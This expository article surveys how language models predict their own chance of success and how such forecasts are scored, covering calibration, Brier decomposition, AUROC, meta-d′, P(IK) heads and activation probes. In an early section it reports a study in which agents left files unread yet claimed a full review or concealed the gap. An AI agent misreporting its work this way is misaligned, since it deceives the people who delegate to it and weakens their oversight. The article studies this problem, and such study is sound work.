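# Language models' predictions of their own task success as a sign of competence

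## What is being predicted, and what would make it a sign of competence

Self-prediction is a model's estimate of the probability that it will succeed, or has succeeded, at a given question or task. Researchers get these estimates by asking the model for a percentage, by reading off the probability it puts on a word such as "True", or by training a small extra component that turns the model's internal activity into a number. Competence is how often the model succeeds on a stated set of tasks. In people, accurate self-prediction and competence tend to go together. Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) note in their survey of the field, *Metacognition in LLMs*, that students' ability to monitor and regulate their own thinking correlates strongly with academic performance, and that weak students often overestimate themselves. This evidence from people does not establish that a language model that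 forecasts its own success well is also competent.

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) opens with the example of a software engineer who needs to fix an error in an authentication service. She considers giving the job to a coding agent, a language model that works in a loop and can read files, edit them and run commands. Before any code exists, she asks for the chance of success and gets 72%. The estimate rises to 78% while the agent works and to 92% when the patch (the set of changes to the code) is complete. She then asks for a hostile review, and the estimate is still 85%, but the patch fails.

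These numbers came from separate agents running on the same underlying model as the agent that wrote the patch. Kaddour and colleagues used the same model so that the forecasters would differ in what they could see, not in how capable they were. So the "self" in self-prediction is the model, and the forecast can come from a different run than the one that does the task.

One failed patch is weak evidence against a 92% forecast, because even when 92% is exactly the right probability, about eight in every hundred such tasks will fail. The case is worth telling because of how the engineer planned to use the number.

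### Why a forecast might have to stand in for a check

Ideally, a person who delegates work would check the result. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, lists verifiability, or how difficult and costly it is to validate the outcome, among the basic properties of a task. A mathematical proof in a formal language is highly verifiable because a machine can check it, so the delegator needs no trust. Open-ended research is hard to verify, so the delegator must either trust whoever does the work or rely on slow, expensive oversight.

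Even where people can check a model's work, they may not keep up. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company whose management wanted to double output with AI tools. Output roughly doubled after ten months. Each reviewer then handled about twice as many changes as before, and the remaining human review was increasingly approval without comment. The study covers only one company, and it doesn't prove that quality fell, since the rate at which developers had to undo changes stayed flat. But it does show that review can become less thorough without anyone deciding that it should.

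*The End of Code Review* (2026) goes further and proposes that an independent agent review the code that agents write, with people stepping in only when an agent flags uncertainty or a change crosses a fixed risk threshold. The model's estimate would then largely determine which changes a person reviews. An estimate of 92% would hardly count as flagging uncertainty, so the engineer's broken patch would have gone through without human review unless something else about it looked risky.

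She could instead read the agent's closing account of its work, but that account may be misleading. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Tosato, 2026) asked agents to review sets of files and compared their final responses with logs of the files they had opened. In 67.9% of runs the agent left at least one file unread, and in 80.4% of those incomplete runs the response either claimed a full review or did not disclose the gap. An advantage of probabilities over such accounts is that anyone who collects enough of them can compare them with what happened.

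### Before, during and after

The moment at which the estimate arrives limits both what it can draw on and what a delegator can do with it.

Before the attempt, the forecaster has only the task to go on. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, call an estimate made at this stage in-advance confidence. Kaddour and colleagues let the forecasting agent read the bug report and the existing code but not run or change anything, because an agent free to experiment might start solving the problem and then judge its own half-finished solution instead of the task. An estimate made before the attempt can be used to decide whether to begin the task, pass it to someone else or leave it alone. Barkan and colleagues stress that this matters most where failure has serious consequences. Their example is a cyberattack, in which a failed step can give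 the attacker away, so an agent that foresees its failures would also be more useful to a criminal.

During the attempt, the forecaster can also see the agent's reasoning and actions so far, and the results of those actions. If estimates of success fell reliably as a run went wrong, a supervisor could stop the run early or call in a person before it used more time and money.

A forecast made after the attempt can draw on the finished work, and it informs the decision to accept that work or send it to a reviewer. Barkan and colleagues call this after-the-fact confidence. It may be the most accurate of the three forecasts because the forecaster has the most information, but this needs testing, since in the engineer's case the estimate rose as the failure developed.

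*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, introduced the shorthand researchers use for these quantities. P(IK), "probability that I know", is the estimated probability that the model will answer a question correctly, based on the question alone. P(True) is the probability a model assigns to a particular answer, usually its own, being correct. Kaddour and colleagues added P(IS), "probability that I succeed", for tasks of many steps. In their illustration, P(IK) concerns whether the model knows the capital of France, while P(IS) concerns whether it can fix a bug through a series of file edits, commands and test runs. Researchers can ask for P(IS) at any point in a run, whereas P(IK) applies only before there is an answer and P(True) only afterwards.

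P(IK) and P(True) estimate different things. Kadavath and colleagues describe P(True) as a question about the world, because whether Canberra is the capital of Australia does not depend on who proposed it. P(IK) is a question about the model. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *On Calibration of Large Language Models* how this difference affects the perfect estimate. A particular answer is either right or wrong, so the perfect P(True) is 100% or 0%. The perfect P(IK) is the share of attempts that would be correct, because language models usually pick their words partly at random and can answer the same question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next. If a model answers a question correctly in seven attempts out of ten, the perfect P(IK) is 70%, although any single attempt will make it look too low or too high.

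Kadavath and colleagues caution that a model that learns to estimate P(IK) well may have learned how hard questions are in general, rather than which questions it in particular can answer. Its estimates could then be accurate without containing any information specific to that model.

### Calibration and discrimination

A model's success rate on a task is the share of its repeated attempts at that task that succeed. Its base rate is the average of its success rates over a set of tasks. Two models with the same base rate of 50% can differ in how predictable their successes are. If one model always solves the same half of the tasks and never solves the rest, a good forecaster can tell in advance which tasks it will solve. If the other solves every task half the time, the best forecast anyone can make before an attempt is 50% for each task.

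An estimator is well calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) gives the standard example that 75% of the answers given 75% confidence should be correct. Overconfidence is the average predicted success minus the actual success rate, and a negative value means underconfidence. Zero overconfidence does not guarantee calibration, because errors in opposite directions can cancel. Suppose a model attempts equal numbers of tasks it always solves and tasks it never solves. If it predicts a 20% chance of success on the first kind and 80% on the second, its average prediction matches its actual success rate of 50%, even though it gives the higher probability to the tasks it fails.

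Discrimination is how well the estimates separate the tasks a model solves from those it fails, regardless of how high or low the estimates are overall. Psychologists call it sensitivity. The usual measure is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

A model can do well on calibration and badly on discrimination, or the reverse, as an invented example shows. Models A and B each attempt the same ten tasks once and solve the same four.

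| Task | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved? | yes | no | no | yes | no | yes | no | no | yes | no |
| Model A's estimate | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Model B's estimate | 90% | 80% | 80% | 90% | 80% | 90% | 80% | 80% | 90% | 80% |

Model A is perfectly calibrated on these tasks because it predicts a 40% chance of success every time and succeeds 40% of the time. But since its estimates are all the same, they don't help someone decide which four results to keep, and its AUROC is 0.5. Model B is overconfident by 44 percentage points, predicting 84% success on average and achieving 40%. Yet it gives every success a higher estimate than every failure, so its AUROC is 1.

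A delegator who took B's numbers at face value and accepted anything above 75% would accept six failures. One who had kept a record of past outcomes would notice that this model succeeds when it predicts 90% and fails when it predicts 80%, and could correct for it. This correction after the fact is called recalibration. It would not help with Model A, because its ten identical numbers would still be identical after any adjustment.

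### Four claims in one sentence

Models A and B are equally competent, at least on these ten tasks, and their self-predictions have almost nothing in common. So the statement that self-prediction goes with competence needs unpacking before anyone can test it. It can mean four things:

- (a) Within one model, higher estimates mark the items it gets right.
- (b) Across tasks, a model predicts itself better on the kinds of task where it performs better.
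- (c) Across models, the better self-predictor is the more capable model.
- (d) Across scale, self-prediction and performance improve together as models grow.

Claim (a) is about discrimination, and Model B satisfies it fully. The claim has two readings, which *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) treats separately. The first is that estimates distinguish tasks the agent tends to solve from tasks it tends to fail. The second is that they distinguish attempts that will succeed from attempts that will fail when the agent tries the same task repeatedly. A forecaster who knew only how hard each task was could do well on the first reading but would have no way to tell attempts at the same task apart.

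Claim (b) compares kinds of work. If a model solves 95% of arithmetic problems and 50% of legal ones, the claim predicts that its estimates of its own success will be better in arithmetic. But the few arithmetic failures might be random slips that can't be predicted from the problem, while the legal questions might divide clearly into those about familiar statutes and those about obscure ones. The model's estimates would then distinguish right answers from wrong ones in law but hardly at all in arithmetic, the opposite of what (b) predicts.

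We can add to the table a Model C that solves nine of the ten tasks and predicts a 90% chance of success on each. Model C is far more capable than Model B, but its predictions have no discrimination, so claim (c) fails for this pair if self-prediction is measured by discrimination. Model C is much better calibrated than Model B, so the claim holds if the measure is calibration. Anyone who asserts (b), (c) or (d) therefore has to say which kind of "better" they mean. Barkan and colleagues avoid one common confusion by examining separately whether a model's estimates distinguish its successes from its failures and whether more capable models do this better.

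Steyvers and Peters suggest a version of claim (d), that larger models may have both better calibration and better discrimination. This could be true even if (c) is false. For example, one company's larger models might be both more competent and better at predicting their own success than its smaller ones, while another company's even more capable models predict theirs poorly. Even if both abilities improve with scale, that wouldn't show that one depends on the other. Children's height and vocabulary also increase together, but height is a poor measure of vocabulary.

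So evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for another, and people who delegate work rely on different ones. The engineer with a single agent and a queue of patches needs (a) so that she can read the doubtful patches first. If she plans to accept every patch above a fixed predicted chance of success, she also needs calibration. A manager who sees accurate forecasts on database repairs and concludes that the agent is good at those repairs is assuming (b). A manager who chooses between two agents by comparing how often their forecasts came true is assuming (c). A team that expects the next, larger model to forecast its own failures better because it will also fail less often is assuming (d).

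## How predictions are scored, and why a weak model can score well

To test any of these claims, a researcher has to summarize a list of estimates and outcomes in a few numbers. The usual numbers depend on how often the model succeeds as well as on how well it predicts, so a poor forecaster can score better than a good one. Two invented models, each attempting the same 100 tasks once, show how this happens.

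- Model W is weak. It solves 2 tasks and predicts a 2% chance of success on every task.
- Model S is stronger and solves 50. It predicts 80% on fifty tasks, of which it solves 40, and 20% on the other fifty, of which it solves 10.

Someone who delegates work can use Model S's predictions to give that model the tasks marked 80% and pass the rest to a person. Model W's predictions correctly lead her to expect failure, but they don't help her find the two tasks it solves.

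### Expected calibration error

To compute the expected calibration error, or ECE, researchers sort the predictions into bins by size. In each bin they take the gap between the average prediction and the share of tasks solved. They then average the gaps, with more weight on the fuller bins:

> ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) · |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of predictions in bin m, N is the total number of predictions, accuracyₘ is the share of tasks in the bin that the model solved, and confidenceₘ is the model's average prediction for those tasks. Model W and Model S both have an ECE of 0, the best possible score. If Model S raised every prediction by 20 percentage points, to 100% and 40%, its ECE would be 0.20.

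A model's ECE depends on how its predictions are grouped into bins. Suppose Model S swapped its two predictions and gave 20% to the tasks it mostly solves and 80% to the tasks it mostly fails. If the 20% and 80% predictions went into separate bins, its ECE would be 0.60. With a single bin it would be 0, because the average prediction and the actual success rate are both 50%. Kadavath and colleagues used ten bins with an equal number of predictions in each, while other researchers divide the probability scale into equal intervals. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, complain that papers rarely justify their choice of bins.

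Model W's constant estimate gets a perfect ECE, as Model A's did, and better bins would not change that. For this reason, *CALIBER* (2026) warns against relying on ECE alone.

### The Brier score and its three parts

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the prediction sᵢ and the outcome yᵢ, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure:

> Brier = (1/N) · Σᵢ (sᵢ − yᵢ)²

Lower is better. It is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the probability they actually believe. (This also makes it a candidate for a training reward.)

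Each of Model W's 98 failures contributes 0.02², or 0.0004, and each of its two successes contributes 0.98², or 0.9604. The average over the 100 tasks is 0.0196. Model S's predictions were off by 0.2 on 80 tasks and by 0.8 on the other 20, so its average is 0.16. The weak model's Brier score is therefore about one-eighth of Model S's, and lower is better.

A method from weather forecasting explains where the difference comes from. In *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973), Murphy split the Brier score into three terms:

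> Brier = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty
>
> calibration error = Σₖ (nₖ / N) · (fₖ − Pₖ)²
>
> resolution = Σₖ (nₖ / N) · (fₖ − b)²
>
> uncertainty = b(1 − b)

Pₖ is one of the distinct values the model predicts, nₖ is the number of tasks with that prediction, fₖ is the share of those tasks the model solved, and b is the base rate. Meteorologists call the calibration error "reliability", although a higher value means worse calibration.

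Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, shows that the terms can be computed from the scores of three forecasters: the original model, the same model after recalibration, and a forecaster that always predicts the base rate. Recalibration replaces each prediction with the observed success rate for that prediction. Calibration error is how much recalibration improves the model's score. Resolution is how much better the recalibrated model scores than the base-rate forecaster, and uncertainty is the base-rate forecaster's own score.

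| | ECE | Brier | Calibration error | Resolution | Uncertainty | Gain over base rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model W | 0 | 0.0196 | 0 | 0 | 0.0196 | 0% | 0.50 |
| Model S | 0 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 36% | 0.80 |
| Model S, predicting 20 points higher | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 20% | 0.80 |

Model W's entire score is uncertainty. The score is low because nearly all its outcomes are the same, and anyone who knew its base rate could match it. Model S's outcomes are harder to predict. Always predicting its base rate of 50% would score 0.25, and Model S improves on that by 0.09, or 36%. This proportional gain, 1 − Brier / [b(1 − b)], is a fairer basis for comparison than the raw score.

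As the last row shows, recalibrating the overconfident version of Model S would lower its Brier score from 0.20 back to 0.16, but no further. Zhu and Ebert, who work on weather forecasts, note that statistical correction can in principle always remove calibration error but cannot improve resolution.

With few tasks, the split can be badly misleading. If a model never gives the same estimate twice, each estimate belongs to a single task, so its observed frequency is 0 or 1. Recalibration on those same tasks then appears to produce perfect forecasts, even if the original estimates were random numbers. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts through decomposition of the empirical score* makes the general point that the split, when computed on a finite sample, overstates what recalibration could achieve. It is safer to work out the correction on one set of tasks and score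 it on another.

Siegert also warns that the base rate is often too easy to beat. Suppose the fifty tasks on which Model S predicts 80% are all short and the other fifty are all long. Anyone with a record of the model's past results by task length could make the same 80% and 20% predictions, so its 36% gain over the base rate would be no use to them.

Researchers need only an estimate and a right-or-wrong label for each task to compute any of these scores, and most benchmarks already supply the label. Even so, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in reports on nine recent model families, including those for GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

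### What perfect self-knowledge would score

Model S's score of 0.16 may look mediocre, but it may also be the best score possible. Suppose a forecaster knows that a model's success rate on some task is p. The outcome of a single attempt still varies, so if the forecaster states s, the expected squared error is:

> p(1 − s)² + (1 − p)s² = (s − p)² + p(1 − p)

The best choice is s = p, which removes the first term on the right but leaves p(1 − p). Even if a model states the exact success rate for every task, its expected Brier score is therefore the mean of p(1 − p). This is 0.25 if every success rate is 50%, 0.09 if every one is 10% or 90%, and 0.0196 if every one is 2% or 98%. Lower scores are better, so the score favors models that nearly always fail or nearly always succeed at each task.

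The uncertainty term b(1 − b) equals the mean of p(1 − p) plus the variance of p across tasks. That variance is the highest resolution that can be expected of a forecast made before the attempt. If Model S's success rates are 80% on half of the tasks and 20% on the other half, the variance is 0.09 and the floor, the mean of p(1 − p), is 0.16. Model S's forecasts would then match its success rates exactly, but its Brier score would still be eight times Model W's. Its AUROC of 0.80 would also be the highest that can be expected of a forecast made before the attempt.

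The floor can be low even when the base rate is in the middle of the range. If a model always solves the same half of its tasks and always fails the rest, every p is 0 or 1, and a perfect forecaster would score 0.

A strong model's predictions can also score better simply because the model is more accurate. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, consider a model that states the same confidence q every time and has accuracy a. Its ECE is |a − q| and its Brier score is q² + a(1 − 2q). If two models both state 90% confidence every time, and one is 50% accurate and the other 80%, their ECEs are 0.40 and 0.10 and their Brier scores are 0.41 and 0.17, respectively. The more accurate model looks far better calibrated even though both models made identical predictions.

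They found the same pattern in real models. Across 40 comparisons between pairs of models, larger differences in accuracy went with larger differences in ECE, in favour of the more accurate model (a correlation of −0.67). They propose three ways to control for this:

- Score both models only on questions that both got right or both got wrong. In their experiments this typically kept 78% of the questions.
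- Give different weights to the more accurate model's right and wrong answers, so that its weighted accuracy matches the other model's.
- Have both models rate the same pool of answers.

With these controls, the model that had looked better calibrated often turned out to be the worse one.

Reweighting is less reliable when the models' accuracies are far apart, because the result can depend on which model we reweight. If we reweight Model S to an accuracy of 2%, its Brier score stays at 0.16, because its average squared error is the same on successes and failures, and this is still worse than Model W's score. If we instead reweight Model W to an accuracy of 50%, its Brier score rises to 0.48, which is worse than Model S's. Each model's predictions suit its actual base rate, so whichever model we reweight may look miscalibrated for reasons unrelated to its self-knowledge.

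### AUROC and the choice of tasks

AUROC avoids some of these problems because it uses only the order of the predictions. Ties between a success and a failure count as half:

> AUROC = P(s⁺ > s⁻) + ½ · P(s⁺ = s⁻)

where s⁺ is the prediction for a random success and s⁻ the prediction for a random failure. For Model S, the success has the higher prediction in 64% of pairs and the two predictions tie in 32%, which gives 0.80. For Model W every pair is a tie, so its AUROC is 0.5. The measure ranks the two forecasters correctly.

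But when a model has very few successes, a small change in one prediction can change its AUROC a lot. Suppose Model W had predicted 3% on one of the two tasks it solved and 2% on everything else. That success would rank above all 98 failures, raising the AUROC from 0.50 to 0.75, while the Brier score would barely change.

The choice of tasks matters even more. A model that attempts 100 tasks of medium difficulty, solves 50 and predicts 50% on each has an AUROC of 0.5. Suppose we add 100 trivial tasks, which it always solves and on which it predicts 95%, and 100 impossible ones, which it always fails and on which it predicts 5%. Over all 300 tasks, its AUROC is 0.94 and its gain over the base rate rises from zero to 66%, even though its predictions still don't distinguish the medium tasks it solves from those it fails.

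Almost any forecaster would score well on a mixture of very easy and very hard tasks, because telling a one-line sum from an unsolved math problem requires no knowledge of the particular model. AUROCs from different task sets are therefore comparable only if the sets have a similar spread of difficulty. One solution is to compute the AUROC separately within groups of tasks of similar difficulty.

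### Measures from psychology

Psychologists face a related problem when they measure self-assessment. A person who is good at a task tends to have better evidence for judging their answers, so their confidence separates right answers from wrong ones more clearly, even if they have no special talent for self-assessment. Psychologists correct for this, and Servajean and Servajean (2026) argue in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* that comparisons between language models should correct for it in the same way.

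In one of their experiments, a model read a sentence from which the researchers might have deleted the word "the". It had to decide whether the word was missing and then rate its confidence from 1 to 5. The measure of performance on the task itself is d′ ("d-prime"):

> d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of altered sentences that the model flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of intact sentences that it flags. The function z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, and d′ is z(hit rate) minus z(false-alarm rate). A model that flags 84% of altered sentences and 16% of intact ones has a d′ of about 2, and a model that guesses has a d′ of 0.

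This comes from signal detection theory, which treats each sentence as producing some amount of internal evidence. The model answers "missing" when the evidence exceeds a threshold. Evidence far from the threshold suggests that the answer is right, and evidence close to it suggests that the answer is little better than a guess. The higher d′ is, the more information is available for rating confidence.

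Meta-d′ is the d′ that an ideal user of the evidence would need to produce the confidence ratings the model gave. Dividing it by d′ gives the M-ratio. A value of 1 means the ratings use all the evidence behind the answers, and a lower value, such as 0.7, means they use only part of it.

Servajean and Servajean measured M-ratios from about 0.65 to 0.90 for GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 on three such tasks, with at least 10,000 sentences per measurement. AUROC largely followed performance across tasks, with a rank correlation of 0.9 between AUROC and d′. In one comparison, DeepSeek's model had a higher AUROC when judging whether sentences were positive or negative than Mistral's had when judging whether sentences came from speech or writing, but Mistral's had the higher M-ratio. The M-ratio is an imperfect correction. It depends on assumptions about how the evidence is distributed,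 and Servajean and Servajean acknowledge recent work that challenges its independence from task performance.

A larger problem is that most questions people ask language models don't have two possible answers, so a question like "Who wrote this novel?" has no false-alarm rate. Researchers can use "correct" and "incorrect" as the two alternatives instead, and Servajean and Servajean allow this with caution. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, argues that this relabeling defeats the purpose, because d′ and meta-d′ then both come from the same table of correctness against confidence. Their ratio, the M-ratio, therefore stays near 1 however good or bad the model's self-assessment is. Cacioli used the M-ratio in an earlier version of the paper and withdrew those results.

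He replaced it with a measure from information theory, the share of the uncertainty about correctness that the confidence removes:

> normalised information = I(correct; confidence) / H(correct)

H(correct) is the entropy of the outcomes, or how uncertain we are about a result before we see the model's confidence. I(correct; confidence) is the mutual information, or how much that uncertainty drops on average after we see the confidence. Model S's outcomes have an entropy of 1 bit because half are successes. After we learn its prediction, 0.72 bits remain, so it scores 0.28. Model W scores 0. The measure doesn't require a two-way choice and works the same way for any kind of question.

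In a small dataset, even confidence values unrelated to correctness appear to carry some information about it. Cacioli corrected for this by repeatedly shuffling the confidence values among the answers, measuring the information that remained by chance, and subtracting it. The corrected measure ranked the informativeness of his four models' confidence in the same order as AUROC did.

Normalised information also has limits. It would not change if Model S swapped its 80% and 20% predictions, because a reliably backward forecast is as informative as a correct one. It also depends on which tasks are chosen. It is 0 on the 100 middling tasks above, but 0.67 when the trivial and impossible ones are added.

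Whichever measure researchers use, they need to know which answers were right. Cacioli's original automatic grader often rejected correct answers when they appeared inside a longer sentence. It rejected 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's. When he fixed the grading, one of the four models fell from first to third in how informative its confidence was, although its answers and confidence had not changed.

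### One attempt or many

All the scores so far compare a prediction with the result of a single attempt. In *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, Yang and colleagues call this response calibration and contrast it with capability calibration, which compares the prediction with the model's success rate over many attempts at the same question. The capability version of the Brier score replaces the outcome yᵢ with the success rate pᵢ:

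> capability Brier = (1/N) · Σᵢ (sᵢ − pᵢ)²

The expected ordinary Brier score exceeds the capability score by exactly the mean of p(1 − p), where p is the model's true chance of success on each task. Even a perfect forecaster incurs this penalty for luck, which the capability score removes. Model S scores 0 on the capability score if its true success rates match its predictions of 80% and 20%. Model W also scores 0 if it has a 2% chance on every task, as it predicts. But if it always solves the same two tasks and never solves the others, it scores 0.0196, because a better forecaster could have predicted which tasks it would solve. A single run through the tasks cannot distinguish these two versions of Model W.

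To estimate the success rates, Yang and colleagues had three small open models answer each question 100 times, which gives a standard error of at most 5 percentage points. This is practical for short questions but would take a very large amount of compute for agent tasks that last hours. A single answer was a poor guide to capability. When they drew one answer per question from Olmo-3-7B-Instruct on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, both the questions it got right and the ones it got wrong had success rates anywhere from 0 to 100%.

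The difference matters if a user plans to let a model try repeatedly. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A model with a 10% success rate on a question will usually fail the first attempt but will almost certainly succeed at least once in 64. Yang and colleagues compared two ways to predict this chance on 500 competition mathematics problems. One used the actual result of a single attempt, and the other used a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations to estimate the success rate from the question alone. For Olmo, the single-result method was slightly more accurate than the probe for one attempt (mean squared error of 0.035 versus 0.037) but much less accurate for 64 (0.080 versus 0.015).

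Capability scores still depend on the base rate. When Yang and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B for its chance of success on SimpleQA, a harder set of factual questions, its stated probabilities had a capability Brier score of 0.467. This was worse than the 0.311 expected from random numbers between 0 and 1. After recalibration the score was 0.027, but this doesn't show that the model became an excellent forecaster, because on any question set where a model succeeds 3% of the time, always predicting 3% scores 0.03 at worst. Random numbers are also much easier to beat than the base rate. For Model S, they would have an expected capability score of 0.17, while always predicting 50% would score 0.09.

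## Predicting whether an answer is known: self-checks, trained heads and probes

Most current ways to have a model predict its success on a single question derive from the methods for estimating P(True) and P(IK) that Kadavath and colleagues tested in 2022. They used four Anthropic models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, whose count is a rough measure of its size). The models had been trained only to continue text, without the later training that produces a chat assistant. They were far weaker than today's models, so their scores are out of date, but researchers still use the methods.

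### Asking a model to check its own answer

The 52-billion-parameter model gave well-calibrated probabilities on multiple-choice questions, as long as the question listed lettered options. But choosing among options only requires comparing them. When Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration became much worse, and the model seemed biased against picking that option. They therefore asked the model about one answer at a time.

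To measure P(True), researchers first have the model answer the question at a temperature of 1, which means it chooses each word at random in proportion to the probability it gives that word. They then put the question and the answer into a new prompt and ask whether the proposed answer is (A) True or (B) False. P(True) is the probability that the model gives to writing "(A)" next.

The tests of P(True) covered trivia questions (TriviaQA), arithmetic, passages with the last word missing (LAMBADA), school-level math word problems (GSM8K) and short Python programs (HumanEval). With only a fixed, general-purpose prompt, the largest model's P(True) separated right answers from wrong ones quite well, but the probabilities were inaccurate. They tended to be near 50%, and in arithmetic nearly every answer, including the wrong ones, got more than 50%.

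Adding 20 worked examples from the same task, each with a question, a proposed answer and a verdict, improved calibration much more than AUROC. A plausible reason is that the examples show how often answers to this kind of question are right. That helps a model set the general level of its estimates but doesn't help it much to tell which answers are wrong.

P(True) also improved when the prompt showed the model several of its own sampled answers before asking it to judge one. For a question about the third US president, the prompt listed James Monroe, Thomas Jefferson, John Adams, Thomas Jefferson again and George Washington, then asked whether James Monroe was correct. This helped on all the short-answer tasks, but less on word problems and programs, perhaps because two correct programs rarely look alike, so repetition is a weaker clue.

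Kadavath and colleagues tried to use the variety of a model's answers as a sign of ignorance. They drew 200 answers per question and measured their entropy, which is high when the answers vary a lot. Low entropy went with correct answers on trivia, but entropy became less informative on HumanEval as models grew, because the larger models wrote many different programs that all worked.

Models have difficulty judging their own answers. If a model answers "James Monroe", it already rates that answer as plausible, whereas it may easily reject a wrong option written by someone else. The model also has no explicit way to tell whether it wrote the text it is judging. When models of different sizes judged their own and one another's answers, smaller models' answers were always easier to sort into right and wrong, whichever model judged them. Larger models were better judges, even of their own answers.

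P(True) was still useful. Accuracy on the answers with a P(True) above 50% was well above the model's overall accuracy, and the gap widened with model size. The Brier scores for arithmetic, word problems and programs were less encouraging, because the smallest models failed nearly every item and, like Model W, could score well by always predicting failure.

### Training a model to predict its success rate

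To train a model to estimate P(IK), Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each question and graded them. If 20 were correct and 10 were wrong, they put the question into the training data 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with the label "I don't know".

They then gave the model an extra output, called a value head, which converts its internal state at the end of the question into a number between 0 and 1. They trained the head and the rest of the model together. For a question where a share q of the sampled answers is correct and the head predicts s, the average training penalty is:

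> loss = −[q · log s + (1 − q) · log(1 − s)]

This is lowest when s = q, so the head's best prediction for the example question is 67%, even though no single label is 67%. This training changes the whole model, so the forecaster is, strictly speaking, a modified copy of the model whose answers it predicts.

The researchers also tried training the model to write its chance of success as a percentage. They hoped this version would adapt to new tasks after a few examples, but they saw no major gains in early experiments and continued with the head.

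The head learns to predict how often the model answers correctly, which can differ from whether the model knows the answer. Kadavath and colleagues credit Owain Evans with the example of asking a model for a composite number between 1 and 100. A model that picks a number at random will be right about three-quarters of the time, even if it doesn't know what "composite" means.

The table gives results for two versions of the 52-billion-parameter model, one trained only on trivia and the other on the first four tasks, so neither was trained on GSM8K. For the AUROC, a question counts as known if the model answered it correctly in more than half of the samples.

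| Task | AUROC, trivia only | AUROC, four tasks | Brier, trivia only | Brier, four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

A head trained only on trivia distinguished the arithmetic problems the model solves from those it fails, with a higher AUROC than on trivia itself. The wide range of difficulty in the arithmetic set, from 4 plus 9 to 423 times 740, makes a high AUROC easy to get. On the other new tasks, the AUROC was between 0.61 and 0.69, which is better than guessing but well below what the same model achieved after training on those tasks.

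Calibration transferred worse than ranking. Heads trained on trivia mostly underestimated the model on new tasks. On LAMBADA, the trivia-trained head gave low estimates to everything, and its Brier score was 0.431, much worse than the 0.25 from always predicting 50%. Training on four tasks instead of one improved the AUROC on GSM8K but turned underconfidence there into overconfidence. On an unfamiliar kind of work, users could put some trust in such a head's ranking of the questions but almost none in its percentages.

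Larger models generally had higher AUROC on tasks outside the training data and were better calibrated on trivia, but this evidence comes from four sizes of one model family.

The head also responded to information in the prompt, although no such information had appeared in its training. The largest model estimated an 18% chance that it knew which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013. The estimate rose to 78% when the researchers put a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question. Articles also raised the estimates across TriviaQA, and short articles raised them more than long ones, presumably because the answer is easier to find in a short article.

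Kadavath and colleagues came close to testing whether any extra text on the topic makes the head more confident, by adding hints to GSM8K problems. The more of a correct solution the hints showed, the higher the head's estimate generally went. Hints that led to a wrong answer partly fooled the model but produced lower estimates than good hints, and hints from a different problem lowered the estimate. So the head took some account of whether the text helped. It may still have learned only about questions in general, since a comparison of two equally large models gave only slight evidence that it had learned about this model in particular.

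### Probes on an unchanged model

A trained head requires a full round of fine-tuning, which changes the model, while a probe only reads the model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes as the model processes text. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) tested one of the simplest possible probes. They recorded one layer's activations at the last token (a word or part of a word) of the question, before the model had written anything. The model then gave its most probable answer, and they graded it.

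Let μ_true be the average activation over the questions the model got right and μ_false the average over those it got wrong. The probe is the direction from one average to the other, and a new question with activation h gets a score for how far it lies along that direction:

> w = μ_true − μ_false
>
> score(h) = (h − μ) · w / ‖w‖

where μ is the midpoint between the two averages. The score is not a probability, so only its AUROC matters here. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues chose such a simple probe deliberately. A complicated classifier could work out correctness from scattered clues, but if a single straight line is enough, the model already holds the information in a form that is easy to read. The probe also needs little data. It worked well after 160 trivia questions, and 2,560 were enough to match the full set of 48,540. The signal was weak in the early layers and levelled off around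 the middle of the network.

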